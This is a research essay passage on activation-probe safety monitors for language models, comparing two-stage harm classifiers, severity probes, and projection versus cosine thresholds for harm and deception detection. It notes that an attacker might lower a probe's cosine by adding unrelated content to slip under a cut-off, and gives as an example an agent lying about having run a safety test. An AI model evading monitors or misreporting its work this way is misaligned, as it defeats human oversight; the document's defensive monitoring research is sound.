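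Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons seem to be the most thoroughly tested system of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe to screen every exchange between Claude and its users. Exchanges that score high enough go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found an attack that drew answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to computing costs.

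The probe's training labels indicate only whether an exchange contains content that the model should refuse. That is enough for a first stage, because a high score only has to justify a second look. The score can be wrong fairly often, and how far it exceeds the threshold doesn't have to mean anything. In an earlier version that used a small language model as the first stage, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

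### Testing harm scores against severity

No published study seems to have correlated an activation probe's score with rated severity among messages that are all harmful. McKenzie and colleagues came closest by comparing probabilities with average stakes ratings, but they removed the messages with middling ratings. *Safety Beyond the Interface* reports F1 scores of 83–99% on three datasets, but these measure only how well its probes separate harmful from harmless text.

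*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the data for a better test. It contains more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 models, across 57 narrow categories. An experimenter could run these outputs through an open model, record the projections and compare them with the severity ratings within each category. Since all the outputs are meant to be harmful, the probe's ability to separate harmful from harmless text couldn't by itself produce a correlation with severity.

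The ratings are the weak point of this test. Ma and colleagues use an automated grader to score each output's harmfulness from 0 to 1, and another model to pick the more harmful of two outputs from different models. The two sets of scores correlate at only 0.41. If that correlation also holds for single outputs, and the two methods are equally noisy with independent errors, even a perfect severity probe would correlate at only about 0.64 (the square root of 0.41) with either one. An experimenter who found 0.5 might wrongly conclude that the probe was mediocre. The 0-to-1 grade suits the test better, because the result of a comparison depends on how harmful the other output is.

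Anthropic could run a similar test on its own data. In the attacks on its classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues graded each answer by how many points it covered from a list for that question. Comparing those grades with the probe's scores would show whether the scores rise as answers become more useful to an attacker.

If the yes-or-no direction does not track severity, a probe trained on graded labels might. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) tests such probes in models that interpret images, on tasks such as rating how attractive a picture is. The correlation between predicted and true rank was at least 0.756 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and reached 0.938. However, these results required a prompt that described the rating scale. With a neutral prompt, the correlation on one dataset was only 0.26–0.37. A model may not compute severity unless the task requires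 it, so a monitor might have to add a question about severity, as the FIBS monitor adds a question about honesty.

### Projection or cosine for harm

A harm monitor has to detect harm and estimate how bad it is, because the appropriate response depends on severity. A mildly risky question may need a sentence of advice, while a request for help with a chemical attack may need a refusal and a report to a human.

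The projection is a reasonable choice for detection because other content in the same activation doesn't reduce it. A request for a nerve agent inside a chapter of a novel is as dangerous as the same request on its own. Projections also detected more harmful prompts than an angle did in Llorente-Saguer's comparison, although the two measures used different reference directions. The main objection is that people may read a projection of 8 as twice as bad as one of 4. Training on yes-or-no labels doesn't justify that reading, and the scores for "the" and "terrorism" show how misleading it could be.

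A cosine is closer to what the model's next module receives after normalisation, and it is easier to compare between models. Mohammad and Bayazıt found that the cosines of harmful prompts rose through the layers in much the same way in four model families. But an attacker might be able to lower the cosine by adding unrelated content. If the rest of activation A grew from 19.1 to 38.2, its projection would stay at 6, but its cosine would fall from 0.3 to 0.16, below the cut-off of 0.2. It is unclear how easily text can do this. In Llama models, it may be nearly impossible at the last prompt token, because norms vary so little at that position.

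Requiring both a large projection and a large cosine makes most sense where a false alarm has serious consequences, such as when the monitor cuts off a reply without a second check. It is a poor choice for a first stage, because severe cases that fail either condition never get a severity estimate. For harm monitors, a low threshold on the projection followed by a separate severity probe seems the best of these options.

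### Projection or cosine for deception

The FIBS definition treats deception as either present or absent, so the cosine discards no information about degree, and the argument for using it is somewhat stronger here. In Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, probes for the truth of an answer did equally well with and without the norm. Truth isn't the same as honesty, but no one seems to have run the comparison for deception. However, normalisation addresses a problem that deception monitors may not have. Their false alarms on sarcasm, confessions and role-play probably arise because those activations point along the probe's direction, and dividing by the norm doesn't change that.

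The projection has a track record, since the linear deception probes described here all threshold a weighted sum of standardised activations. However, the threshold depends on the setting. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* avoids fixed thresholds in its evaluation because none is comparable between training methods, or between familiar and unfamiliar data. Natarajan and colleagues subtract the median score on ordinary chat, which corrects the offset but not a rise in scores across all texts about deception. The difference between "Yes" and "No" answers corrects for the transcript itself, so it is probably a better remedy than switching to the cosine.

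Requiring both would reduce false alarms from unusually long or short activations, but it adds little evidence that the model lied, because both numbers come from the same direction. Requiring agreement between two probes with different training data would be more informative. For example, one probe could be trained on instructions to deceive, and the other could read the model's answer to a follow-up question. A confession might trigger a false alarm in the first probe but should not in the second, since a model that has just confessed can truthfully answer "Yes" when asked whether it deceived anyone.

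Some lies are more serious than others, mostly because of what they are about. A deception probe could give the same score to an agent that lies about having archived a newsletter and one that lies about having run a safety test. A higher score would not identify the worse lie. To review likely lies in order of their stakes, the operator would need a separate estimate of those stakes, perhaps from a probe like McKenzie and colleagues'.
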